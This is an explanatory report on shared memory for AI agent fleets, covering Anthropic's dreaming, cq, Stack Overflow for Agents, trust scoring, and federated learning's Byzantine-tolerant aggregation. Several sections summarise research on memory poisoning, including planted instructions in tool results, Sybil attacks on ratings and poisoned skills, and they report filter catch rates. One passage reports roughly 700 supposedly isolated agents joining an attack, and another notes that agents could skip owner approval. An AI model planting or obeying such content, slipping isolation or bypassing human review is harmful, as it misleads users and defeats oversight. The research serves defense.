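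In the process described in Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer selects a memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them and writes a new store, usually within minutes or a few hours. The model merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. The latest value can be wrong, for example if an agent mistook a temporary outage for a permanent change.

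The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one if it is worse. To use the new store, the developer attaches it to future sessions. Sessions already in progress keep the old store, so an urgent correction has to be made there too. Deleting the old store also deletes its version history, which may be the only record of the session that first produced a lesson.

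The limit of 100 sessions is small for a large fleet. If 1,000 agents each do 20 tasks a day in separate sessions, one dream can cover only 0.5% of the day's work. A fault that affects 1 task in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 randomly chosen sessions. Developers would do better to select sessions that failed or drew complaints, but they would still miss failures nobody had noticed.

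### Anthropic's tests and its customers' claims

Anthropic published tests of its memory features in November 2026. In one, agents searched a database to answer a series of questions, each in a new session. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it. The agents received the correct answer after every question, so the feedback was unusually reliable, as it was in the Spark test.

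Another test showed how dreaming can correct a mistake. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a Claude agent playing the video game Pokémon Red that had to cross a cave from west to east. The agent had wrongly noted that a building near the entrance was on the east side, so it thought it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and went back to the previous town. In a second run, a dream compared the notes with the session log and corrected the location, and the agent then got through the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single example, but it shows why a company should keep full trajectories as well as the lessons drawn from them.

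Anthropic also had agents build a wiki, over 128 sessions, from about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Qubit reports that on 25 test questions, answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the grading criteria early on and 48% at the end. A search tool alone reached 53%, and the two together reached 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens (short pieces of text) per question. The documents contained about 420 million tokens, so reading them all once would use as many tokens as were saved over 21,000 questions. Park adds that the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where finding a single document was usually enough.

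The most impressive figures come from customers. In its announcement of the memory feature, Anthropic reports that the Japanese online retailer Rakuten cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97% and that Wisedocs sped up its document checks by 30%. In its launch post for dreaming, Anthropic says the legal software company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold with the feature in its own tests. The announcements don't give the starting rates or the number of tasks, so a sixfold rise could mean going from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Like GitHub's A/B tests, these figures also don't separate the benefit of sharing memory from the benefit of having memory at all.

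### Checking before storage or cleaning up afterward

Some problems need to be caught before a memory is stored. Deleting a password from a shared store the next morning doesn't help if other agents have already read it. SAP's gate can stop the password before it reaches the pool. A flawed lesson can also mislead many agents between one nightly dream and the next.

A dream reviews notes later, so it can use more evidence than SAP's curating model. It can compare many sessions, including ones in which agents tried to follow the advice. SAP's model receives a few changed lines from one developer's notes, so it can't check whether the advice has worked for anyone else. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) also lets agents save notes quickly and has a trained model reorganize them later. It matched or beat the strongest other memory systems on three benchmarks, with a substantially smaller store.

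But a later review can also turn an error into an accepted fact. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation and had it rewrite its memory every night. The experiment did not use Anthropic's dreaming feature. After the last night, the agent answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 14% when it kept only the most recent text that fit in its memory.

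Zou then changed details in 40% of the messages before each rewrite, and the score fell to 60%. The model often stored a wrong detail even when another message still contained the right one. On questions where this could happen, the agent answered 40% correctly, compared with 75% without the changes. When Zou instead put passages from *Moby-Dick* into the conversations, the model usually identified them as unrelated and left them out, and recall did not consistently fall.

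In the Pokémon test, the note was wrong but the log was right, so comparing them exposed the mistake. In Zou's experiment, the log itself contained the errors. A fleet's logs can contain similar errors, for instance when a user gives an agent false information, and a model that reviews the logs can't correct those errors without outside evidence.

Companies can combine the two approaches using Anthropic's existing tools. Working agents would have read-only access to the shared store, and dreams would generate proposed changes from their sessions. A company could scan each new store for secrets and have a person review the changes before attaching the store. But this would delay useful lessons, so those about common faults would need a faster route, such as immediate human review.

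## cq and Stack Overflow for Agents: lessons shared between strangers

A company that runs its own pool knows whose agents write to it and can block any that cause trouble. This is harder when the agents belong to strangers. Two services launched in 2026 are meant to let such agents share lessons about programming. Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the organization behind the Firefox browser, announced cq in March. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers have answered each other's questions since 2008, followed in June with Stack Overflow for Agents. Outsiders still can't add to cq's public pool, and neither company has shown that its service improves agents' work.

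### What an agent stores in cq

cq calls each lesson a knowledge unit. In the format set out in Mozilla.ai's *Schema*, a unit contains a summary of what happened, an explanation of why it matters and an action to take. For the payment service in the earlier example, the summary might be "Failed payments return 200" and the action "Read the 'error' field before confirming an order." Each unit also has at least one topic tag. Searches compare tags, so an agent that looks for "checkout" could miss a unit tagged only "payments."

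Agents use four main operations. They query the store before unfamiliar work, propose a unit when they learn something new, confirm a unit that proved correct, and flag one that is stale, incorrect or a duplicate. A new unit starts with a confidence of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within a range of 0 to 1.

Five confirmations are therefore enough to reach the maximum if nobody flags the unit, whereas SAP's trust score moves much more slowly. The confidence score isn't a probability, however. If a lesson fails for 30% of the agents that report on it, ten reports add 0.7 and subtract 0.45 on average, so confidence still tends to rise toward 1. It tends to fall only when flags make up more than 40% of the reports.

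A confirmation contains only the unit's ID, not the task or the conditions. An agent can explain a flag, but the server doesn't pass the explanation on to agents that query the unit. Those agents may see that someone called the lesson incorrect without learning, for example, that it fails only on an older version of the service.

Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* describes three tiers: a local store on one machine, an organization's shared store, and a public pool called the global commons. A person has to approve a unit before it moves up. Companies would remove internal details before nominating a unit for the public pool, while individuals could nominate theirs directly. In *Proposal*, his draft plan for cq, Wilson (2026) adds that a company should keep its own copy whatever the public reviewers decide. The reviewers could combine several nominations into a more general lesson.

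### A public pool that outsiders can only read

At first, cq's users had to keep everything on one machine or run their own server. By May 2026, Mozilla.ai had opened a hosted service, which it describes in *cq exchange*. Users sign in with a GitHub or Google account and get a private store that their agents can reach from anywhere. Users can accept or reject their agents' proposals in a browser.

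The service also includes a public pool that any agent can search. Mozilla.ai chooses everything in it, and nobody outside the company can add or nominate a unit. In late November 2026, Mozilla.ai's *Introduction* still listed community nominations as a future feature. Neither document gives the pool's size.

### Posts that other agents verify

Stack Overflow (2026) opened its service to agents in beta on June 10. A person claims an agent by logging in with a Stack Overflow account, which ties the agent's record to the person's reputation on the site. The agent can then write three kinds of post. A question describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has tried. A "TIL," short for "today I learned," explains what caused a particular problem and how the agent solved it. A "Blueprint" is a reusable design for a type of system. Stack Overflow sets its highest standard for Blueprints because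 a bad one could mislead every agent that builds that type of system.

Stack Overflow says that people approve what gets published, and InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* also reports that human approval is required. For this, agents load a skill file that instructs them to show their owner a draft before publishing it. The announcement doesn't mention anything that would stop an agent from ignoring that instruction. Some owners also won't be able to judge the draft because, as Stack Overflow points out, people can now build software just by describing what they want.

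After publication, agents and developers who try the advice report what worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. These reports appear with the post, alongside votes and replies, and give later readers much more information than a bare confirmation in cq. Agents earn reputation by verifying other posts, not by writing their own, which should encourage testing. It could also encourage agents to file reports without testing anything, and Stack Overflow doesn't explain how it would detect this.

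The announcement gives no figures on use. In October, EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported that people were at one point creating agents on the service at up to ten times the earlier rate, but that multiple doesn't show how many agents there are. Agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions and answers, according to PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*.

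Many of the site's existing users disliked the idea. The announcement on its discussion forum had a score of minus 48 when the blog post *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (2026) appeared. The service depends on experienced people to catch bad advice, but the human site has become much quieter. Mozilla.ai's announcement, *cq* (2026), reports that the number of questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025.

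Stack Overflow also promotes the posts to AI companies as material for training models. If a company trains a model on a bad post, deleting the post won't remove the lesson from the model. Copies of that model might then confirm the post because they learned from it.

### Trust through use

In its announcement, Mozilla.ai sums up its approach as "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." This is reasonable because documentation can be wrong or out of date, and an agent that has just called a service may know more about its current behavior than an expert who hasn't.

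The announcement's example shows the difficulty. The example is a claim that Stripe returns 200 with an error in the body when a program sends too many requests. Wilson's sample unit for this claim has 847 confirmations from 312 organizations. These numbers are illustrative, since the sample's history begins in January 2025, before work on cq began in March 2026. Stripe's reference page describes a 200 as a success. An agent that found such a unit in a real pool would have to choose between hundreds of confirmations and the company's documentation. Only Stripe's reply to a program that had exceeded the limit would settle which was right.

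Use is also poor evidence that advice works when agents can't see that something went wrong. In a pool like cq, Jayaram and colleagues' agent might well have confirmed the advice about pages of results without noticing the flaw.

Popularity is an even weaker guide. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's average rating barely correlated with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma, the site's reputation score (0.02). A second model's ratings of some of the comments largely agreed with the first's, though both models could share blind spots.

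### What ten confirmations are worth

The value of a confirmation depends on where it comes from. Suppose half of all proposed lessons are right. An agent that tests a right lesson confirms it 90% of the time. An agent that tests a wrong one confirms it 30% of the time, because the failure doesn't show. Each independent confirmation therefore triples the odds that the lesson is right, which start at 1 to 1. After ten independent confirmations, the odds are 3^10, or 59,049, to 1.

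Suppose the agents read the lesson first and expect it to work, so they confirm a wrong lesson 80% of the time. Each confirmation is then only 1.125 times as likely if the lesson is right as if it is wrong, and ten of them raise the odds that it is right to about 3.2 to 1. If one person runs ten identical copies that all make the same mistakes, their confirmations count as one. If that person planted the lesson and would confirm it regardless, their confirmations provide no evidence.

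| Source of the ten confirmations | Odds that the lesson is right | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents that test it independently | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| Ten agents that read it first and expect it to work | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Ten identical copies run by one honest person | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Ten accounts run by the person who planted it | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed rates, but cq's formula gives a confidence of 1.0 in all four cases if the server accepts every confirmation.

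Most confirmations in cq probably come from agents that read the lesson first, because an agent needs a lesson's ID to confirm it and normally gets the ID from a search. An agent that solves the problem alone and only then finds the lesson provides better evidence for it. This can happen in the review cq offers at the end of a session, which searches for existing lessons before proposing new ones. Mozilla.ai uses this search to avoid duplicates, but it could also count these rediscoveries separately from ordinary confirmations.

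### Reputation as community memory

Cairn, Chard and colleagues' rating system, treats reputation itself as a community's memory. An agent looks up a service before using it and afterward adds a rating between 0 and 1, optionally with a written reason. Cairn combines the ratings in this formula:

score = cμ + (1 − c)/2

Here μ is the average rating, with one extra rating of 1 and one of 0 included so that a few early ratings can't push it to an extreme. The confidence *c* is n/(n + 3), where *n* is the number of ratings after Cairn reduces the weight of older ones. Ten perfect ratings on the same day give a μ of 11/12 and a *c* of 10/13, for a score of 0.82. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so without new ones the score falls to 0.72 after three days and continues to fall toward 0.5.

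This limits the influence of a single rating, but one person can still submit many. If a service's owner opens ten accounts and gives a perfect rating from each, the score is also 0.82. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and Chard and colleagues describe it as a fundamental threat.

In simulations, Cairn worked well while most raters were honest. As the share of agents that gave everyone the lowest rating approached half, Cairn began to classify nearly all the honest agents as bad. An attacker in a pool of lessons may need far fewer accounts than this suggests, because if only three honest agents have reported on a lesson about a rare fault, four false accounts are a majority. Research on federated learning has established formal limits on how many bad contributors a system can tolerate, but these limits offer little protection if one person can pose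 as any number of contributors.

Cairn also worked only if agents kept using peers with bad ratings. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 1.00. When agents avoided partners with low or uncertain ratings, the F1 score fell to 0.07, because the liars stopped receiving the requests that would have exposed them. In a pool of lessons, similar avoidance could keep a good lesson from recovering after a few false flags, because few agents would try it again.

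Warnings were harder to find than recommendations. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's 933 ratings using descriptions of tasks that agents had already done. The tool or data source used for the task appeared in the first five results in 34% of searches if its ratings were mostly negative, and in 72% otherwise. If a search turns up no complaints about a service, an agent can't assume the service is safe.

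Cairn quickly discounts old evidence, which suits a service that may break or recover within days. This would work much less well for lessons about rare faults, because their confirmations would lose almost all their weight within a month. Wilson suggests that a unit's confidence should start to fall only after 90 days without a new confirmation.

### Identity and human review

Both companies want to connect agents to people or organizations that others can hold responsible. Stack Overflow's login should discourage abuse by owners who have a good reputation to lose. It does less to stop someone who opens new accounts, unless the site gives newcomers' reports less weight, and the announcement doesn't mention such a rule.

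Mozilla.ai plans to address this by valuing diversity among the agents that confirm a unit. Under *Architecture*, three agents from three independent organizations would carry more weight than 800 agents from two. Readers would also see which model families had confirmed a unit, because copies of one model may share a misunderstanding. But version 0.3.1 of *Schema* has no standard field for the number of organizations or the model families, and its formula adds the same 0.1 for every confirmation.

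Wilson also considers requiring contributors to put down a deposit that they lose if their lessons turn out to be bad. He warns that a rich company could treat the lost deposits as an advertising cost and fill the pool with advice to use its own products. He would therefore give deposits less weight than independent confirmation and human review. He also suggests making new lessons hard to propose and existing ones easy to confirm. This would slow down someone who plants many lessons, but easy confirmation would also help someone with many fake accounts.

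He wants organizations, not their agents, to be accountable for what they contribute. But his proposed agreement would free contributors from liability for what other people's agents do with a lesson. An organization that shared a bad lesson might lose reputation but wouldn't have to pay for the damage.

That leaves much of the work to human reviewers. Wilson would give them two or three units at a time and withdraw a reviewer's privileges if users often flagged units that reviewer had approved. He acknowledges that reviewers can judge only whether a unit looks correct, general and safe. They can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. A reviewer might easily spot an advertisement but miss a plausible false claim about an error code.

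### No measured benefit so far

Mozilla.ai's and Stack Overflow's announcements and documentation include no measurements showing that either service improves agents' work, and no known independent test shows it either. Stack Overflow promises fewer failed attempts and faster development but gives no data. Wilson's savings of about 12,000 tokens and four minutes come from an imagined task, and he leaves measuring real savings to the last of the project's four phases. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's ratings and searches, but not whether agents that consulted it did better work.

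A fair test would compare agents that use the public pool with agents that have their own memory and can search the web. Many agents can already find Stack Overflow's older answers through web search. ShareMem's results suggest the pool would help most with unfamiliar tools, but ShareMem's simulated users belonged to one organization and none tried to plant false lessons.

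## Experiments on false lessons in agent memory

A public pool such as cq will eventually admit a false lesson. In experiments on other memory systems, agents often followed false memories, whether these came from a mistake or an attack. Most of the experiments tested a single agent with its own memory, so there is much less evidence on how a false lesson spreads through a fleet.

### Agents copy stored mistakes

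Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that learn from stored examples instead of written lessons. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a path for a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, each agent retrieves one to four similar past tasks and what it did in them.

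The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent copies wrong answers too. If the agent then saves the wrong answer it copied, the memory holds two examples of the same mistake.

Xiong and colleagues gave the agents 1,200 to 2,392 tasks each and compared four rules for what to save. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

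| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a comparison with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, even though their memories grew to more than 2,000 examples. Having a language model approve what was saved helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse this way than with its starting examples alone. Many pools have only this kind of check, because nobody knows the correct answers in advance.

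To measure the effect of the stored mistakes, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. Its lead over the original version kept growing when the agent saved everything or only what a language model approved, and disappeared when the agent saved only paths close to the correct one.

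The researchers also tried deleting examples that had led to poor results. When they judged those results against the correct answers, the success rate on hospital records rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. An operator who wants to withdraw lessons that lead to failures therefore needs a reliable way to tell which tasks failed.

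### Mistakes that return after deletion

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which an agent follows a wrong rule, its trajectory records what it did, and a model later distills the same rule from that trajectory. The error could therefore persist after the original lesson is deleted. In the payment example, an operator might delete the advice to "send it again" but keep the trajectories of agents that followed it. A nightly review could then produce the lesson that agents normally send payments twice.

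Their solution is to store trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. Before each task, the agent retrieves relevant trajectories and either uses them directly or has a model turn them into guidance. After the task, it discards the guidance. The researchers compared this with a version that kept the guidance for later tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Success when discarding guidance | Success when keeping it |
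|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld (household tasks) | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop (online shopping) | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the guidance hurt performance in all four cases, though less with the stronger Qwen model. Wang and colleagues also found that faulty rules tended to appear after earlier faulty rules, but neither result proves that earlier errors caused later ones. The stored guidance may also have taken up space that more useful trajectories could have filled, as near-duplicates did in ShareMem's add-only pool.

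The method would be harder to use across a fleet. Agents would have to share full trajectories, which FederatedSkill avoids for privacy reasons. Nobody could review the lessons in advance, because each would exist only during a single task. The trajectories would still contain any mistakes the agents made. The number of model calls is less of an obstacle, since the method needed fewer on average than the three other memory designs in the comparison.

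### One user's rule applied to another user

A lesson that is correct for one user can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition and gives the wrong number.

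The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable in its original context. They tested the conventions on two agents running GPT-4o, a hospital-records agent with a shared memory and a Slack assistant that could see every user's earlier conversations. They matched each convention with up to three related tasks from other users, all of which the agent could complete correctly without the shared history. They then measured the contamination rate, the share of attempts in which the earlier conversation changed the result.

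The rate was 57% in Slack, 60% on one hospital database and 71% on another. On the database with the 71% rate, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, so the user had no sign that anything had gone wrong. On the other, which has a more complicated structure, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures.

The rates are this high partly because the researchers chose conventions and tasks that would conflict. The rates measure how often an agent misapplies a convention when it has the chance, but not how often that chance comes up. ShareMem reports far fewer confirmed mix-ups of this kind in ordinary benchmark tasks.

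### MemoryDojo: following a planted instruction

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how long a planted instruction keeps affecting an agent. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of everyday tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. During the first task in a sequence, a tool returns a result containing an attacker's instruction. The attacker does nothing after that, so the instruction can affect later tasks only through the agent's memory.

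The benchmark has two main measures. Behavioral reach is the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it does so. For example, if two sequences each have ten later tasks and the agent does what the attacker wanted in just one of the 20, behavioral reach is 50% and task-level reach is 5%.

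The researchers compared five memory systems on 93 sequences, each with one type of task, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They then had a second model refine the attack for each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the instruction | Task-level reach | Behavioral reach | Task-level reach, refined attack | Behavioral reach, refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
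| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

Before refinement, the highest rates were 45.70% of sequences and 21.02% of later tasks, both with A-MEM. Four of the five systems stored the instruction in some form almost every time, but they differed widely in how often they returned it. In one banking example, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word but left it out of the facts it gave the agent. When the agent did retrieve the instruction, it obeyed less than a quarter of the time.

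Letta's two rates are almost the same, which suggests that the attack affected few sequences but most of the later tasks in each. This may be because Letta keeps some memories in the agent's context permanently.

When an agent followed the instruction, the record of that task could also enter memory as a new copy of it. With A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one later copy. Deleting the original entry may therefore not stop the attack.

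The attack was weaker when the agent started with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation in memory. Task-level reach was then 5.3% with Memora and zero with Letta. This is encouraging for large pools, where a false lesson competes with many others. But with Memora, the agent still followed the instruction at least once in 45% of the sequences. The agent's success at its ordinary tasks hardly changed, so a test like SkillClaw's could easily miss the attack.

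### Why eager memory is easier to poison

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which an agent's memory gets written:

- The agent reads a text that tells it to remember something.
- The developer has told it to save anything relevant, and it decides what qualifies.
- It summarizes its history when its context fills up or a session ends.
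- It turns a completed task into a skill.

Attackers can try to exploit all four through web pages, emails or files that the agent reads. The researchers' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 tests of such attacks. They used it to compare OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent, running both on the same model. Hermes saved the planted content in 66.67% of tests and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Once the content was in memory, Hermes acted on it in a later session 64.70% of the time, compared with 17.40% for OpenClaw. Averaged over the types of attack, the chance of success at both steps was about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

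Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how readily the agents use memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search. The two agents may differ in other ways that matter, and the researchers tested only one model. But MemoryDojo's results also fit this explanation, since the two systems that returned the planted instruction most often also had the highest task-level reach before refinement.

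This is a difficult tradeoff for a pool, because a useful lesson also helps more agents if they save and retrieve it readily. Skills may need the most caution. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compares planted content in conversations, memories and skills, and reports that skills were the most vulnerable overall. An agent loads a skill to follow it, but may treat a memory as background information.

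Models can sometimes correct a false memory on their own. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* describes tests of 20 models, which tended to correct planted facts that conflicted with their existing knowledge but not planted preferences. This probably won't reliably protect a pool, because a pool's most useful lessons concern things a model couldn't have learned in training, such as a company's internal tools.

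### How much is known about spread between agents

MemoryDojo and MPBench both follow a single agent's later tasks, and MPBench explicitly excludes memory shared by several users. In a shared pool, a false lesson might affect a smaller proportion of tasks because many agents do unrelated work, but it could still cause more total harm because so many agents can read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, raises the reasonable concern, without measuring it, that a corrupted shared store can spread errors faster than each agent's own checks can contain them.

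In the most relevant experiments, contamination tests with GPT-4o showed that one user's conventions could change another user's results, and Chen and colleagues' attack on SkillClaw showed how a minority of sessions could put harmful behavior into a skill meant for everyone. Neither the tests nor the attack followed a false lesson through a large fleet over time.

In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single model call chose the actions of two robots. An attack aimed at one robot also affected the other in three of five runs in one round of tests and in all five runs in another. The attack stopped spreading when each robot had its own model call, even though the robots still shared a task list and memory.

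*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the largest experiment, a 2024 simulation by Gu and colleagues. A harmful input spread through populations of up to one million agents as they chatted in random pairs. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, now an old model, and passed the input along in conversation instead of reading it from a pool.

Agents can also influence each other through unintended channels. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looked for such channels between supposedly separate test runs. In one benchmark's scoring software, one attempt could overwrite another's files, while another benchmark kept its trials separate. Such a channel lets information spread, but the outcome depends on what the agents do with it. According to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages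 in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack.

### What defenses catch and what they cost

Dash and colleagues tested four existing defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. They measured how many memory attacks each defense caught and how often it flagged harmless content.

| Defense | Attacks caught | Harmless content flagged |
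|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

A pool that rejected everything CommandSans or DataFilter flagged would lose about half of its useful content. PromptArmor had a much lower rate of false alarms, but it would still raise many in a large pool. Suppose agents propose 100,000 lessons and 100 of them are poisoned. At the rates in the table, PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the poisoned lessons, miss the other 32, and flag about 1,000 good ones. A pool can lose 1% of its good lessons without much harm, but a person who reviewed all the flagged lessons would see about 15 false alarms for every real attack.

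The false lessons that a filter misses would probably be the most plausible ones. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks that contained recognizable instructions, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experiences. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. A false fact can read just like a true one, so checking a pool also requires evidence from outside the text, such as the code that GitHub's agents checked when they caught the false memories GitHub had planted.

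Another approach is to clean up each memory before saving it. Yang and colleagues, who measured contamination between users, had a model remove personal preferences and local rules from each exchange. If the model couldn't separate these from the useful content, it saved nothing. In Slack, this cut contamination from 57% to 6%. It worked less well for the hospital agent, where the rate fell from 71% to 33% on one database and from 60% to 41% on the other.

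The hospital agent also stored the code it had written, and the cleanup changed only the accompanying text. If one user had asked for costs in whole dollars, the cleanup removed that instruction, but the stored code still rounded every cost. Skills that include scripts could have the same problem. The researchers measured how much contamination remained but did not measure whether the cleaned memories were still as useful.

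In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked personal assistants through incoming messages. The attack got false content into memory about 98% of the time and activated it in later tasks about 60% of the time. Their defense, AM-Sentry, has a policy on what the agent may save, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that reviews each memory when the agent retrieves it. They tested each policy level with the screen on and off, and also measured how well the agents remembered information and completed ordinary tasks. They report that the defense greatly reduced the attack's success and made the agents only slightly less useful.

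Developers can prevent some errors without judging whether a memory is true. The memory-security survey describes MemLeak, a study in which a shared store returned other users' private entries. Giving each user a separate section of the store blocked these leaks, and so did checking who owned an entry before the agent could use it. However, applying either rule to every lesson would end sharing. *Always-On Agents* recommends a more flexible rule, under which saving an entry to a shared store may keep or narrow its scope but never silently widen it. One user's definition of "last year" would then apply only to that user until someone decided to apply it to others.

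## Federated learning: combining contributions when some are bad

Filters and scope rules won't keep every false lesson out of a pool, so the pool should still work when a few of its contributors are bad. Researchers have studied this problem closely in federated learning, where many devices train one model together. Because the devices contribute numbers, researchers have been able to prove how many bad contributors a server can tolerate. Written lessons are harder to combine, and only part of this work applies to them.

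### Training one model on many devices

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data that may be too private to collect, such as what people type on their phones. A server sends the current model to a random group of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an update listing the change in each of the model's weights. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more data, and adds the average to the model. It then repeats the process with another group. Federated learning needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a standard method of distributed training.

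Averaging also dilutes mistakes. If 100 devices with equal amounts of data take part in a round and one sends a wrong update, the error in the average is a hundredth of the error in that update. But a single device can still damage the model if its error is enormous.

### Byzantine contributors

A Byzantine contributor is a participant that may send anything, whether through fault or malice. The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who compared a group of computers to a commanding general and his lieutenants, some of whom may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, whatever the traitors do.

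In an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the same three researchers, Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a group generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 computers to tolerate *f* faulty ones, because a faulty computer can send different messages to different members. If the computers sign their messages digitally, 2*f* + 1 are enough. In federated learning, every device sends its update to one trusted server, so a bad device can't give each participant a different version, but the server still needs a way to handle the bad update.

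### Five updates, one of them bad

A real update contains millions of numbers, but the problem is the same with a single number. Suppose four honest devices send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3, and a bad device sends 10. The honest updates average 1.075.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all five | 2.86 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages the rest | 1.13 |
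| Norm-bounding with a limit of 1.5 | Shrinks larger updates to 1.5, then averages all five | 1.16 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbors | 1.0 |

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine contributor that knows the other updates can set the average to any value. In the example, it could send −9.3 to make the mean −1, which would push the model in the wrong direction.

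A simple alternative is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This can withstand one bad contributor, but two can cooperate to defeat it. If one sends 100 and the other sends 20.86, the average of all six updates is 20.86. An update equal to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks the second bad update.

Krum, a rule proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, prevents this by ignoring distant updates. If at most *f* of *n* contributors are bad, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors and picks the update with the lowest total. Suppose five contributors, one of them bad, send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10. Krum then uses each update's two nearest neighbors. For 1.0, these are 0.9 and 1.1, so the total is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Krum picks 1.0 because the other totals are higher,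 at 0.05 for both 0.9 and 1.1, 0.13 for 1.3, and 154.9 for 10.

### What Krum's theorem promises

Krum's guarantee requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3, so 5 contributors can include 1 bad one and 100 can include 48. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule to tolerate any minority, which raises the limit to 49 out of 100.

The theorem also makes assumptions about the honest contributors. They must all be estimating the same gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors fastest. Their estimates must be independent and correct on average, and they can't vary too much. Specifically, the true gradient must be more than η times as large as the typical error in an honest estimate, where

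η = √(2 × (*n* − *f* + (*f*(*n* − *f* − 2) + *f*²(*n* − *f* − 1))/(*n* − 2*f* − 2)))

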